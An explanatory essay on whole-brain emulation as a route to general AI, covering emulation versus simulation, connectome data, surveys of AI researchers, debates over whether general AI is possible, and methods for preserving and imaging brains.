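# Whole-brain emulation as a route to general AI, and whether emulations could predict events from past experience

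## What whole-brain emulation is, and what it could be asked to predict

Whole-brain emulation, popularly called "uploading", is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run the model, which should then behave much as the original did, through the same internal processes. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap for the technology after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field again in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, judged that none of the brain models reviewed, including one of a worm with 300 neurons, was yet fully accurate biologically.

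Neuroscientists want emulations to help them understand the brain, and clinicians want to test treatments on them. A working copy of a human brain would also be general AI, meaning software that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. One claim is that emulation is the only programme aiming at general AI. The copy would also have its original's lifetime of experience, which raises the question of what it could predict.

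### Neurons, spikes and the connectome

The working unit of a brain is the neuron, a cell specialised for passing signals to other cells. In the textbook picture from BrainFacts' *The Neuron* (2012), a neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive messages, and an axon that carries messages away and can be a metre long. The signal is usually a spike, a jump in voltage across the cell's membrane that lasts around a thousandth of a second and travels down the axon. The axon meets another neuron at a synapse. At most synapses, the arriving spike makes the first cell release a chemical into a tiny gap, and the chemical pushes the second cell towards or away from firing. The second cell adds up these pushes and fires if the total passes a threshold. The simplest spiking models keep only the adding-up and the threshold and ignore the cell's shape, so modellers call them point neurons.

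Some nervous systems work differently. Most neurons in the worm *C. elegans* probably never spike, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and its motor neurons seem to pass on smoothly varying signals instead.

A connectome is a map of neurons and the synapses that connect them. The worm's covers about 300 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, website version) gives about 70 million neurons for a mouse and 86 billion for a human. A mouse therefore has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse.

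The human figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its popularity suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a 2009 study of four male brains. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same counting method on five female brains and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of about 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap. A full scan would settle the count for the brain scanned. Until then, any estimate of cost or computing power that starts from 86 billion could be off by more than a quarter because of the neuron count alone.

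A map of which neurons connect to which also leaves out much of the state of a brain's network. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes that state in terms of ion concentrations, receptor densities and phosphorylation patterns (chemical tags that change how proteins behave).

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator for an old computer reproduces its processor and memory so that the old programs run, but ignores the underlying electronics. Zanichelli and colleagues apply the idea to brains by distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but can use any internal means to do so. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of physical detail.

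Sandberg and Bostrom put this into symbols. If a brain is in state x(t) at time t and receives input I, its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X, transition rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The second condition excludes a model whose internal processes differ from the brain's and whose outputs match only because of how G is constructed.

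The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a neural network, based on a worm's connectome, that steers the simulated body of a fruit fly. Proper movement in a virtual fly is therefore weak evidence that its controller reproduces the dynamics of a fly's brain.

Taken strictly, the definition in symbols is too demanding for any brain to satisfy. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until two copies diverge, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite work in which three neurons were enough for chaos. They therefore settle for a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. This would make the model's behaviour practically indistinguishable from something the original could have done. An emulation could meet that standard without doing what the original will do, which limits its use for prediction.

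Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate their contrast with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, the model will most likely make up a plausible one. An emulation would retrieve the memory trace itself, or report that there was none.

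This thought experiment slightly overstates emulation's advantage. People often misremember their childhoods, and a faithful copy would misremember them in the same way. A language model can also learn to say that it does not know. But the example does show that no amount of training would let the model recover a fact missing from the diary. On matters the diary does cover, the simulation may do perfectly well at a tiny fraction of the cost.

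### The minimum for an emulation

Definitions based on "the same internal causes" are hard to apply to actual software, so Zanichelli and colleagues also set criteria for what they call a minimal brain emulation. The middle column below follows the website version, and the outer columns give the two ends of the scale in the full report.

| Property | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation | Full emulation |
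|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome | Random or artificial connections | Accurate at the level of synapses | Complete, with verified synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Approximately all | Roughly the whole body's |
| Cell types | One | Diverse | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells |
| Neuron model | Unspecified | At least point neurons | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | The timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |

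The two versions differ on when a model covers a "whole brain". The full report of September 2025 sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons. The website sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, and that stricter version is used here. A well-known fly model from 2024 has, by Schons's account, a little over 127,000 neurons, or about 91% of the 139,255 in the fly connectome. It therefore meets the full report's threshold but not the website's.

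A model can have every item in the middle column and still get the animal's behaviour wrong. The authors treat faithfulness, meaning how closely the model's predictions match the biological brain, as a separate measurement.

The website's list for a minimal emulation also omits plasticity, the brain's capacity to change with experience, and neuromodulators, signalling chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons behave. This matters for prediction because a model could count as a minimal emulation without update rules, the rules by which synapses and neurons change over minutes to years. Such a frozen emulation could respond to questions but could not form lasting memories of them. Schons's stricter list, for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, adds plasticity and neuromodulators, along with neurons modelled in several compartments and a virtual body.

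Some public claims have not met even the low bar. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) lists four ingredients: the graph of connections, connection strengths taken from synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple point-neuron model. Sorting neurons into these two types is one step up from a single cell type on the scale above, but short of the diversity that a minimal emulation needs.

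### From fixed tissue to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom divide whole-brain emulation into scanning, translating the scan into a model, and running the model, with testing as a supporting task. But testing is important enough to count as a separate step.

To scan a brain, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under a microscope. Software then builds the model by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, finding the synapses, sorting the cells into types and estimating the parameters that determine how each one behaves. Running the model requires a computer with enough memory and speed, plus a simulated body and surroundings to give the brain inputs to respond to. Researchers test the model by comparing its activity and behaviour with those of the original.

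That comparison needs recordings of the living brain, which researchers must make before the scan destroys the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues say the recordings help set the model parameters that wiring alone cannot supply and provide the benchmark for the finished model. The benchmark has to use activity held back from the fitting, because a model can match the data it was fitted to and still fail to predict new activity.

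Whole-brain emulation seems feasible because of an assumption Sandberg and Bostrom set out in 2008, that copying a brain does not require understanding it as a whole. They argue that it would be enough to have a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Their example is a theory that synchronised rhythmic firing across the brain binds separate features into one concept. If the theory is true, and the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, then a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythms even if the modellers have never heard of the theory. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that modellers still need some understanding to decide which data matter and recognise when the result is wrong.

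The hard part is deciding which data matter. Whole-brain emulation needs what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which finer details don't affect the larger pattern. A laser has this property, so physicists can predict how the beam builds up without following each atom, but a turbulent fluid lacks it because the large-scale flow depends on the smallest eddies. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants put the right level for a brain between spiking networks and the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of cells. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

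This is also where their sharpest critics disagree with them. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that general AI is mathematically impossible. They object that specifying a brain physically would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles. The objection looks very strong unless scale separation holds, in which case an emulation could ignore most of those particles.

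### How much copying general AI would need

General AI has no agreed definition. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes it as a system with humanlike adaptability and creativity, qualities that are hard to test. The definition in terms of intellectual work is easier to use, and it fits the ranked levels of success that Sandberg and Bostrom drew up for emulations.

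The lowest levels are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines the two. The next level is a model that produces basic brain activity of the right kind, such as the slow waves of sleep. It is followed by a "species generic" emulation, which has the full range of human behaviour and learning but doesn't reproduce any particular person. The level after that is the emulation of an individual, followed by an emulation that could fill a social role, for instance by performing every task in a normal human job.

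A species-generic human emulation would already be general AI, or very close to it, but it would be useless for predicting what any given person will do. The test for an individual emulation is that its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's. Because this test only compares the original with other people, an emulation might pass it and still get many of the original's decisions wrong.

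### Three things to predict

The most modest kind of prediction is to forecast what a brain's neurons will do over the following seconds, given a recording of their activity so far. Schons describes a public benchmark for this, ZAPBench, which covers more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. The first entries included standard time-series models and models that treated the recording as a video and predicted the next frames. Neither approach copies the fish's neural mechanisms. Although a good emulation ought to score well on this test, doing so does not show that a model is an emulation.

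Some papers use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) uses "emulator" for models that predict behaviour and neural activity from past records of both. Only the most complete of these models would capture nearly all the causes at work, so the simpler ones are simulations by those definitions. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, use "emulation" even more loosely, calling a weather forecast a partial emulation of the weather.

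Forecasting what a person will do is much harder. It takes an emulation of that individual, a body for it to act through, and a good guess at what the person will see and hear, since the same brain behaves differently in different surroundings. Because of noise and chaos, a single run shows only one of the things the person might do, but researchers could estimate probabilities by running many copies and counting how often each choice came up. As long as scanning destroys the brain, the original person is dead before the emulation starts, so the forecast concerns what they *would have* done. Researchers could check it only against records of choices the person made before the scan, and only if those records weren't used to build the model.

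Third, an emulation could be asked to forecast events in the world from what the emulated person has learned. A perfect copy of an economist, asked about next year's inflation, would give the same answer as the economist, mistakes included. An emulation can therefore predict what its original would say very accurately and still forecast inflation poorly, and better scanning will not improve the forecast.

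Landgrebe and Smith argue in their 2026 paper that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce a single path through a non-ergodic process, one in which the average along one history differs from the average over all possible histories. The copy would still face the original's problem of forecasting an open world. Their argument is compatible with an emulation forecasting as well as the original did on the day of the scan. A frozen emulation would then fall behind as the world changed, because it could retain nothing that happened after the scan.

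## Is emulation the only programme aiming at general AI?

The claim that emulation is the only programme aiming at general AI could mean that nobody else is trying to build it, that nobody else understands their own route well enough to plan it, or that no other route could work. Each version needs different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject another. Landgrebe and Smith, for instance, hold that emulating human intelligence is the only route and that it is impossible.

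### Who is trying to build it

OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". That is a higher bar than software that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The company's emphasis on AGI has varied, but it has not dropped it as an aim. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's revised principles put less emphasis on AGI than the 2018 version did. Less than two months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed the company's three main goals as an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth.

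Google DeepMind grew out of a laboratory that set out in 2010 to build "general AI systems", and it still describes AGI as the technology that could ultimately transform the world.

Meta and Anthropic are harder to classify. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company is on its way to "personal superintelligence", an assistant that can help anyone with what matters most to them. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported in September that the company still had this goal. Superintelligence usually means something well beyond human ability, but Meta's description would also fit a very good personal assistant. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* says the company's purpose is to develop "advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" and never uses the term AGI.

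Two of the four companies explicitly name AGI as an aim, which refutes the claim that only emulation researchers are trying to build it. None of the companies proposes to copy a brain in these statements.

The emulation field is tiny by comparison. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included, though they admit that the numbers are uncertain. Anthropic says that hundreds of its own staff work on AI safety, so that one company may have about as many people working on safety as there are people working directly on emulation.

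It is also unclear whether most of those 500 people are aiming at general AI. Zanichelli and colleagues list scientific insight as the first reason for pursuing emulation, testing treatments as the second and AI as the third. They say that "others" hope for AI systems built like human brains, which might be easier to align with human values. The order of a list is weak evidence of what several hundred people want, but the 2008 roadmap has a similar emphasis. Sandberg and Bostrom gave scientific, economic, personal and philosophical reasons for emulation, and mentioned AI mainly as a field that could use partial results. Their economic reason comes close to general AI, though, since copyable brains would be valuable largely because they could do people's work.

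The claim that only emulation aims at general AI is wrong, though it would have been closer to the truth some years ago. AI began in the 1950s with the ambition of describing every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that by the early 2010s this had become a distant guiding idea for most researchers, and only a small minority pursued general AI directly. Eth (2017) likewise wrote in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that very little AI research was explicitly directed at AGI. But there was always a minority that pursued it, and in 2020 a survey by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted 72 active projects aiming at general AI. That count is now out of date, and it is useful mainly for showing that many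 projects besides emulation had this aim even before general AI became a commercial race.

### Whether only emulation has a plan

A more careful version of the claim is that others may be trying to build general AI, but only emulation researchers know what they have to do. Sandberg and Bostrom argued this in 2008, writing that emulation appears to have a well-defined goal that engineers could reach by extending current technology, whereas in AI "we do not have any clear metric of how far we are from success". The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum restated the case for emulation in *Everything and More* (2022) before criticising it. He took the metric to be the distance from a complete wiring diagram of a brain, and wrote that, by this measure, emulation was the one path to superintelligence that people "currently appear to understand", if only roughly.

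The argument was reasonable in 2008. Researchers can count neurons, and a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly brain they have since mapped. Nobody could give a similar figure for AI, because nobody knew which ideas were missing or how many.

But a count of mapped neurons measures progress towards a map, and a map may be a long way from a working emulation. Mandelbaum mentions the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, published in 1986, as a sign of progress, yet Schons still judged in 2025 that no model of the worm was fully accurate.

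Mandelbaum's own doubts are about how much detail an emulation needs. He argues that if the brain's chemistry matters as well as its wiring, it is much less clear how to achieve emulation. He also points out that the metric assumes neuroscience can make sense of a connectome without a conceptual breakthrough. He worries in part that conscious experience might depend on the biological material, even if beliefs do not. He allows that a connectome might still be enough to create artificial intelligence, even if it failed to preserve the person. But chemistry could also affect a brain's behaviour, in which case an emulation without it would fail as general AI too.

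A recent assessment from within the field gives little support to the 2008 argument. Zanichelli and colleagues write that brain emulation lacks standardised evaluation criteria, and that researchers still don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Until they know this, they can't say what fraction of the work is done.

Extending current technology also seems unlikely to be enough. Eth argued that emulation probably needs nanoscale probes that could study what happens inside synapses, in living tissue and on a large scale, because much of the brain's information processing happens below the level of the cell. Sandberg (2014), who co-wrote the roadmap, called emulation "far outside current capabilities" and possibly infeasible even in theory.

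AI developers now have their own measures of progress. Meta says that its models are "scaling predictably", and that it uses each generation to check its methods before building a larger one. In a technical post about one of these models, Meta calls it the first step on a "scaling ladder". Altman and Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research, alongside human researchers.

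None of this shows how far away general AI is. A developer who can predict how a larger model will perform on certain tests may not know how much larger it must be to do most of people's intellectual work, or whether size will be enough. A target date is even weaker evidence. This route's main advantage is that it produces a working system at every stage, which developers can test on the intellectual work itself. A partly traced human brain can't do any of that work, so an emulation project could run for decades before anyone discovered that it had recorded the wrong details.

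### What AI researchers thought in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of people which research approaches might contribute the most to "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is close to general AI as defined here. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Respondents could tick as many approaches as they liked. The table gives some of the results for all 170 responses.

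| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms taken from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

None of the most-cited authors selected emulation, while 46% of the AGI conference participants did. Müller and Bostrom found no other significant difference between the groups on this question.

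The AGI participants also had a large influence on the total. They supplied 72 of the 170 responses because 65% of them replied, against 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. The percentages for emulation imply that about 49 responses included it, and about 33 of those came from the AGI conferences. Walsh (2017) made a similar complaint about the whole survey in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noting that only 29 respondents were leading experts in AI.

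The sample is small, but zero out of 29 is still some evidence. If one in ten of the most-cited authors had favoured emulation, a random sample of that size would have included at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the 29 were not a random sample, because they chose to answer, and those with no patience for speculation about human-level machines may not have replied.

The percentages for all seventeen options add up to more than 470%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five. Those who ticked emulation had probably ticked several alternatives as well, rather than endorsing it as the only route.

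The most-cited authors seem to have been right about what would contribute over the next decade or so. The AI systems that followed came largely from three other items in the table: artificial neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. In 2017, researchers at Google Brain invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind almost all of today's large language models. No emulation of a human brain exists, and none of the leading AI systems grew out of an attempt to make one. This doesn't show that emulation would have failed with the same funding, but anyone who still thinks emulation is the only route they understand has to explain why neural networks have produced so much more.

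### Borrowing from the brain without copying it

Many approaches to AI borrow from the brain without coming close to copying one. Eth distinguished whole-brain emulation from AGI that programmers design from scratch and from "neuromorphic" AGI, which is loosely based on principles of the human brain. The boundaries are soft, since a simulation of a generic human brain would fall somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation.

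*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes the same point in terms of degree. Developers could copy the brain very closely and get an emulation. If they took only a few key insights from the brain, the result might be very unlike a human being.

According to Eth, a neuromorphic designer needs a better conceptual understanding of the brain, to choose which principles to borrow, while an emulation project needs more detailed knowledge and probably more computing power, because it has to reproduce so many details. The two approaches share some tools, though, so an advance in neuroscience intended for emulation may help somebody build a neuromorphic system first. This worried Bostrom, who thought neuromorphic AI was the most dangerous of the three. As Eth summarises the argument, neuromorphic AI would be messier than AI designed from scratch,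 and therefore harder to align, and it would not inherit the compassion and other safeguards of an actual person.

Google DeepMind is the clearest current example of a programme with some of its roots in neuroscience, which it lists among the fields its founders drew on, along with machine learning, engineering, mathematics and computing. The connection can be loose, as it was in DQN, one of its early systems. DQN was an artificial neural network, a program built from very simplified versions of neurons. It learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and an instruction to get the highest score. A neuroscientist might recognise the general idea of learning from reward, but DQN learned the games entirely by playing them, without using a scan or recording of a player's brain.

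Language models depend on human brains in a different way, because they learn from what people have written. Such a model only simulates people and does not emulate their brains, though a defender of emulation could say that AI has been copying brains all along, badly and from the outside. If simulation turns out to be good enough for general AI, emulation is not the only route to it.

More survey respondents chose algorithms from computational neuroscience than chose emulation, and the most-cited authors did not differ significantly from the other groups in how often they chose these algorithms. Their objection to emulation evidently did not come from a general lack of interest in the brain.

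### Whether anything else could work

Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* makes the boldest version of the claim. They write that the only way to engineer technology with intelligence comparable to a human's is to create "a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system". They also believe that the brain, as a complex system, cannot be modelled well enough to emulate. Together, these two claims rule out general AI of every kind. If emulation were not the only way, general AI could still arrive by another route even if emulation were impossible.

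William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, disputes the premise in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He begins with Landgrebe and Smith's description of AI as the application of mathematics to modelling the *functions* of the brain. If the functions are what matter, he replies, something other than a brain might be able to perform them.

Rapaport distinguishes simulation from emulation much as the 2008 roadmap does. An emulation has to copy the algorithm, not just the output. For example, two programs can alphabetize the same list of names by quite different procedures, and a user who only wants the sorted list has no reason to care which one is running. Rapaport says that simulation in this sense is the goal for many AI researchers.

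He also argues that building a machine within the range of human intelligence would be much easier than matching one person in every detail. An emulation would have to do the latter, because there is no generic human brain to copy.

Landgrebe and Smith do say that they reject alternative strategies elsewhere in their book. Rapaport objects that the premise moves from "brain" to "neurocognitive system" to "intelligence" as though these were the same thing. Whether intelligence requires a brain is one of the questions AI research exists to answer, so one can't assume at the start that it does.

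Some of the disagreement may come from the word "emulation". Landgrebe and Smith define it as one entity imitating another's behaviour, and say its aim is to "mimic behaviour". Rapaport thinks this is close to his own, stricter meaning. But read literally, the definition would cover any system that behaves like a person, whatever goes on inside it. The premise is then much easier to accept, because a machine with human-level intelligence must match a lot of what people do. But it no longer supports whole-brain emulation, since a language model could qualify. The premise rules out other routes only if emulation means copying the internal causes of behaviour, and that reading needs an argument.

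Rapaport's reply is also limited, because it shows that general AI is conceivable without a copied brain but not whether anyone can build it. The best evidence on that question is what AI systems have already done.

### The record of AI built without copying a brain

By December 2026 the strongest part of that record was in mathematics. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by brute-force search, made up only a fifth of the AI results,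 compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

In theoretical computer science, Khanna, Putterman and Song found a faster guaranteed method for computing the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified the ideas.

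Anthropic reports that in 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other widely used software.

These results are evidence against the idea that only a copied brain could reach human level, at least in subjects where only a small number of highly trained people could previously do the work. They do not cover most of the intellectual work people do, and OpenAI still forecasts that in March 2028 AI systems will work alongside its human researchers.

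### Contaminated benchmarks and new proofs

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith answered the part of the argument from AI's achievements that rests on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Their main complaint is contamination, which happens when the enormous amount of internet text a model learns from includes the test questions and answers. A high score may then reflect memory.

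Their leading example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which top systems had scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its auditors had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Other researchers built a successor, SWE-bench Pro, partly from private code that models were unlikely to have seen. Leading systems scored about 23% on it at its release.

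The evidence is more mixed than it looks. Some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which would understate a model's ability. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems the model had repeatedly failed, so it is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder tasks, so contamination can't explain the whole drop. The reproduced solutions are more damaging, because they show that models had memorised at least some of the answers.

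Landgrebe and Smith give other examples. When researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could fill them in correctly, which is hard to do unless the test was in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect such contamination. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. All this fits Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

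They argue that no machine will *ever* achieve general intelligence, but concede that flaws in the tests can't prove this. They also accept that models still make measurable progress on tests designed to resist contamination, though they describe it as more modest.

But they go further and predict that models will fail properly fresh tests, because the models won't be able to cope with sequences of tokens (the words and fragments of words that language models process) that were absent from their training data.

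A proof of an open problem is about as fresh a test as anyone could devise, because the answer cannot have leaked into the training data if nobody had found it. Mathematicians set the question long before the model existed, so its developers could not have written an easy one, and a persuasively written proof still fails if a step is wrong. In some cases a computer has checked every step. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found new results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes intended to withstand quantum computers, and that the proofs are machine-checked in the language Lean.

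The models may well have only recombined techniques from their training data to produce these proofs. But human mathematicians also learn their techniques from other people's work, and they earn their reputations mostly by finding the combination that settles a famous problem. Companies may also publicise their successes and keep quiet about their failures. That would be a serious problem if the evidence were a handful of hand-picked theorems, but it is less serious for 32 out of a list of 100 ranked without regard to what AI can solve.

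So the contamination objection does not apply to the new proofs, and the prediction about unseen sequences is wrong as stated. Landgrebe and Smith could make a narrower claim instead. They distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", whose behaviour follows explicit rules, and mathematics looks like a good example of a logic system. Their central claim is about open-ended environments, where circumstances keep changing and the past is an unreliable guide, so a machine could prove every textbook theorem and still be very bad at running a hospital ward.

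Driving is a better test of that claim. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith as requiring self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides, and replies that human drivers don't have it either. He would judge the cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total, even if some are of a kind that people would have avoided. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The same month, California barred those cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure.

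## Preserving, imaging and tracing a brain

Before an emulation can run, researchers must preserve a brain, cut or expand it, image it, align the images, trace the neurons through them and correct the tracing. A mistake at any stage can add a false connection to the finished map or omit a real one.

### Fixing the tissue

Brain tissue deteriorates once blood stops flowing through it. To prevent this in laboratory animals, technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels as they kill the animal, then remove the brain. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) describes aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which combines chemical fixation with cold storage. It preserves the brain's wiring and the shapes of its non-neuronal cells, and it should also keep proteins, fats and nucleic acids in place. But it stops all electrical activity, and the chemical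 gradients across cell membranes run down.

The main danger is a delay between the loss of blood flow and the arrival of the fixative, during which some cells may die and some synapses may disappear. The map shows the brain as it was at fixation, so nobody can tell from it whether a missing synapse was lost during the delay or never existed.

Cooling can cause a similar problem. On mature neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the tiny spines that receive many of the synapses disappear in the cold and return in the same places on rewarming. A map of a brain chilled before fixation might therefore lack synapses that the living animal would have recovered. Fixation may also distort fine structure a little. Studies comparing it with rapid freezing have given conflicting results, but Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues judge that the two methods mostly give similar results.

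### Why the scan destroys the brain

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the gap between two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To follow axons and find synapses reliably, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. An ordinary light microscope can't separate features closer together than about 250 nanometres. In a living mouse, brain tissue also scatters so much light that even single cells are visible only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The scanners doctors use on living people are much too coarse to show single neurons.

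Electron microscopes have enough resolution, but they need very thin slices or a freshly exposed surface. In one approach, technicians cut the tissue into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick and pass an electron beam through each one. In another, the microscope images the face of a block, and a diamond knife or an ion beam removes a thin layer to expose the next face. Swelling the tissue also destroys it, because the process locks it into a gel and uses chemicals to unfold its proteins. X-rays can image a block of dead tissue without slicing it, but the radiation needed to see very fine detail can damage the tissue.

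A human brain is about 93 millimetres high, so it would make roughly 3 million slices at 30 nanometres each. If a slice tears or goes missing, an axon running at an angle may reappear across the gap in a slightly different place, next to several others that look just like it.

Small risks add up over such distances. An axon only one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out. If the software has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the axon at each image, and these errors are independent, it will reach the far end less than 1% of the time. To succeed nine times out of ten, it would need an error rate of about one in half a million per image.

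Most brains are also too big for the equipment, so technicians first cut them into thicker pieces. The team that mapped a male fly's nervous system cut it into 66 pieces, according to RedState's *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026). Michał Januszewski of Google, quoted in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, explained that small gaps remain when software puts the pieces back together. His team uses a generative model to make the tissue look seamless, which makes the later steps easier. But the filled-in tissue is a guess, and it could hide a wrong join where two similar axons cross a seam side by side.

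### Electrons, swollen tissue and X-rays

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that light microscopes can resolve its synapses. Technicians embed fixed tissue in a gel that absorbs water, loosen the proteins so they can move apart, and let the gel swell, sometimes repeating the process with a second gel. They can attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins and separately stain all proteins to show the shapes of the cells. In LICONN, a method published by Tavakoli and colleagues in 2025, the tissue grows about 16-fold in each direction, or roughly 4,000-fold in volume. A human brain expanded this much would fill about five cubic metres.

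X-ray imaging for this purpose usually needs a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped particle accelerator, and many research groups compete for time on each one. An international collaboration called SYNAPSE wants to image a whole human brain with X-rays at a resolution of 300 nanometres. It has reached one cubic millimetre per minute, and at that speed a single beamline could image the brain in a little over two years. But a 300-nanometre voxel has 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometre one, so the images would show where cells are and where the major pathways run, but not individual synapses.

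The table compares the three methods, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy | X-ray imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Under 10 nm across the slice; 5 to 100 nm in depth | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth (LICONN) | Under 40 nm in specially prepared samples; 300 nm planned for a whole human brain |
| Speed per instrument | 100 to 200 million voxels a second, averaged over long periods | About 17 million voxels a second (LICONN) | 1 mm³ a minute at 300 nm |
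| Molecular information | Very little | Chosen proteins, more than 20 with repeated staining | Mainly density and chemical elements |
| Main obstacles | Scarce, expensive machines and slow proofreading | Slow imaging and uneven swelling | Access to synchrotrons and synapse-level detail in large samples |

Electron microscopy produced nearly all existing synapse-level maps, and it is still the safest choice for tracing. However, two synapses with different receptors can look the same, which makes it harder to turn the map into a working model. Electron microscopy also often misses gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells and are only about 2 nanometres wide. A map can therefore be excellent on chemical synapses but miss many electrical ones.

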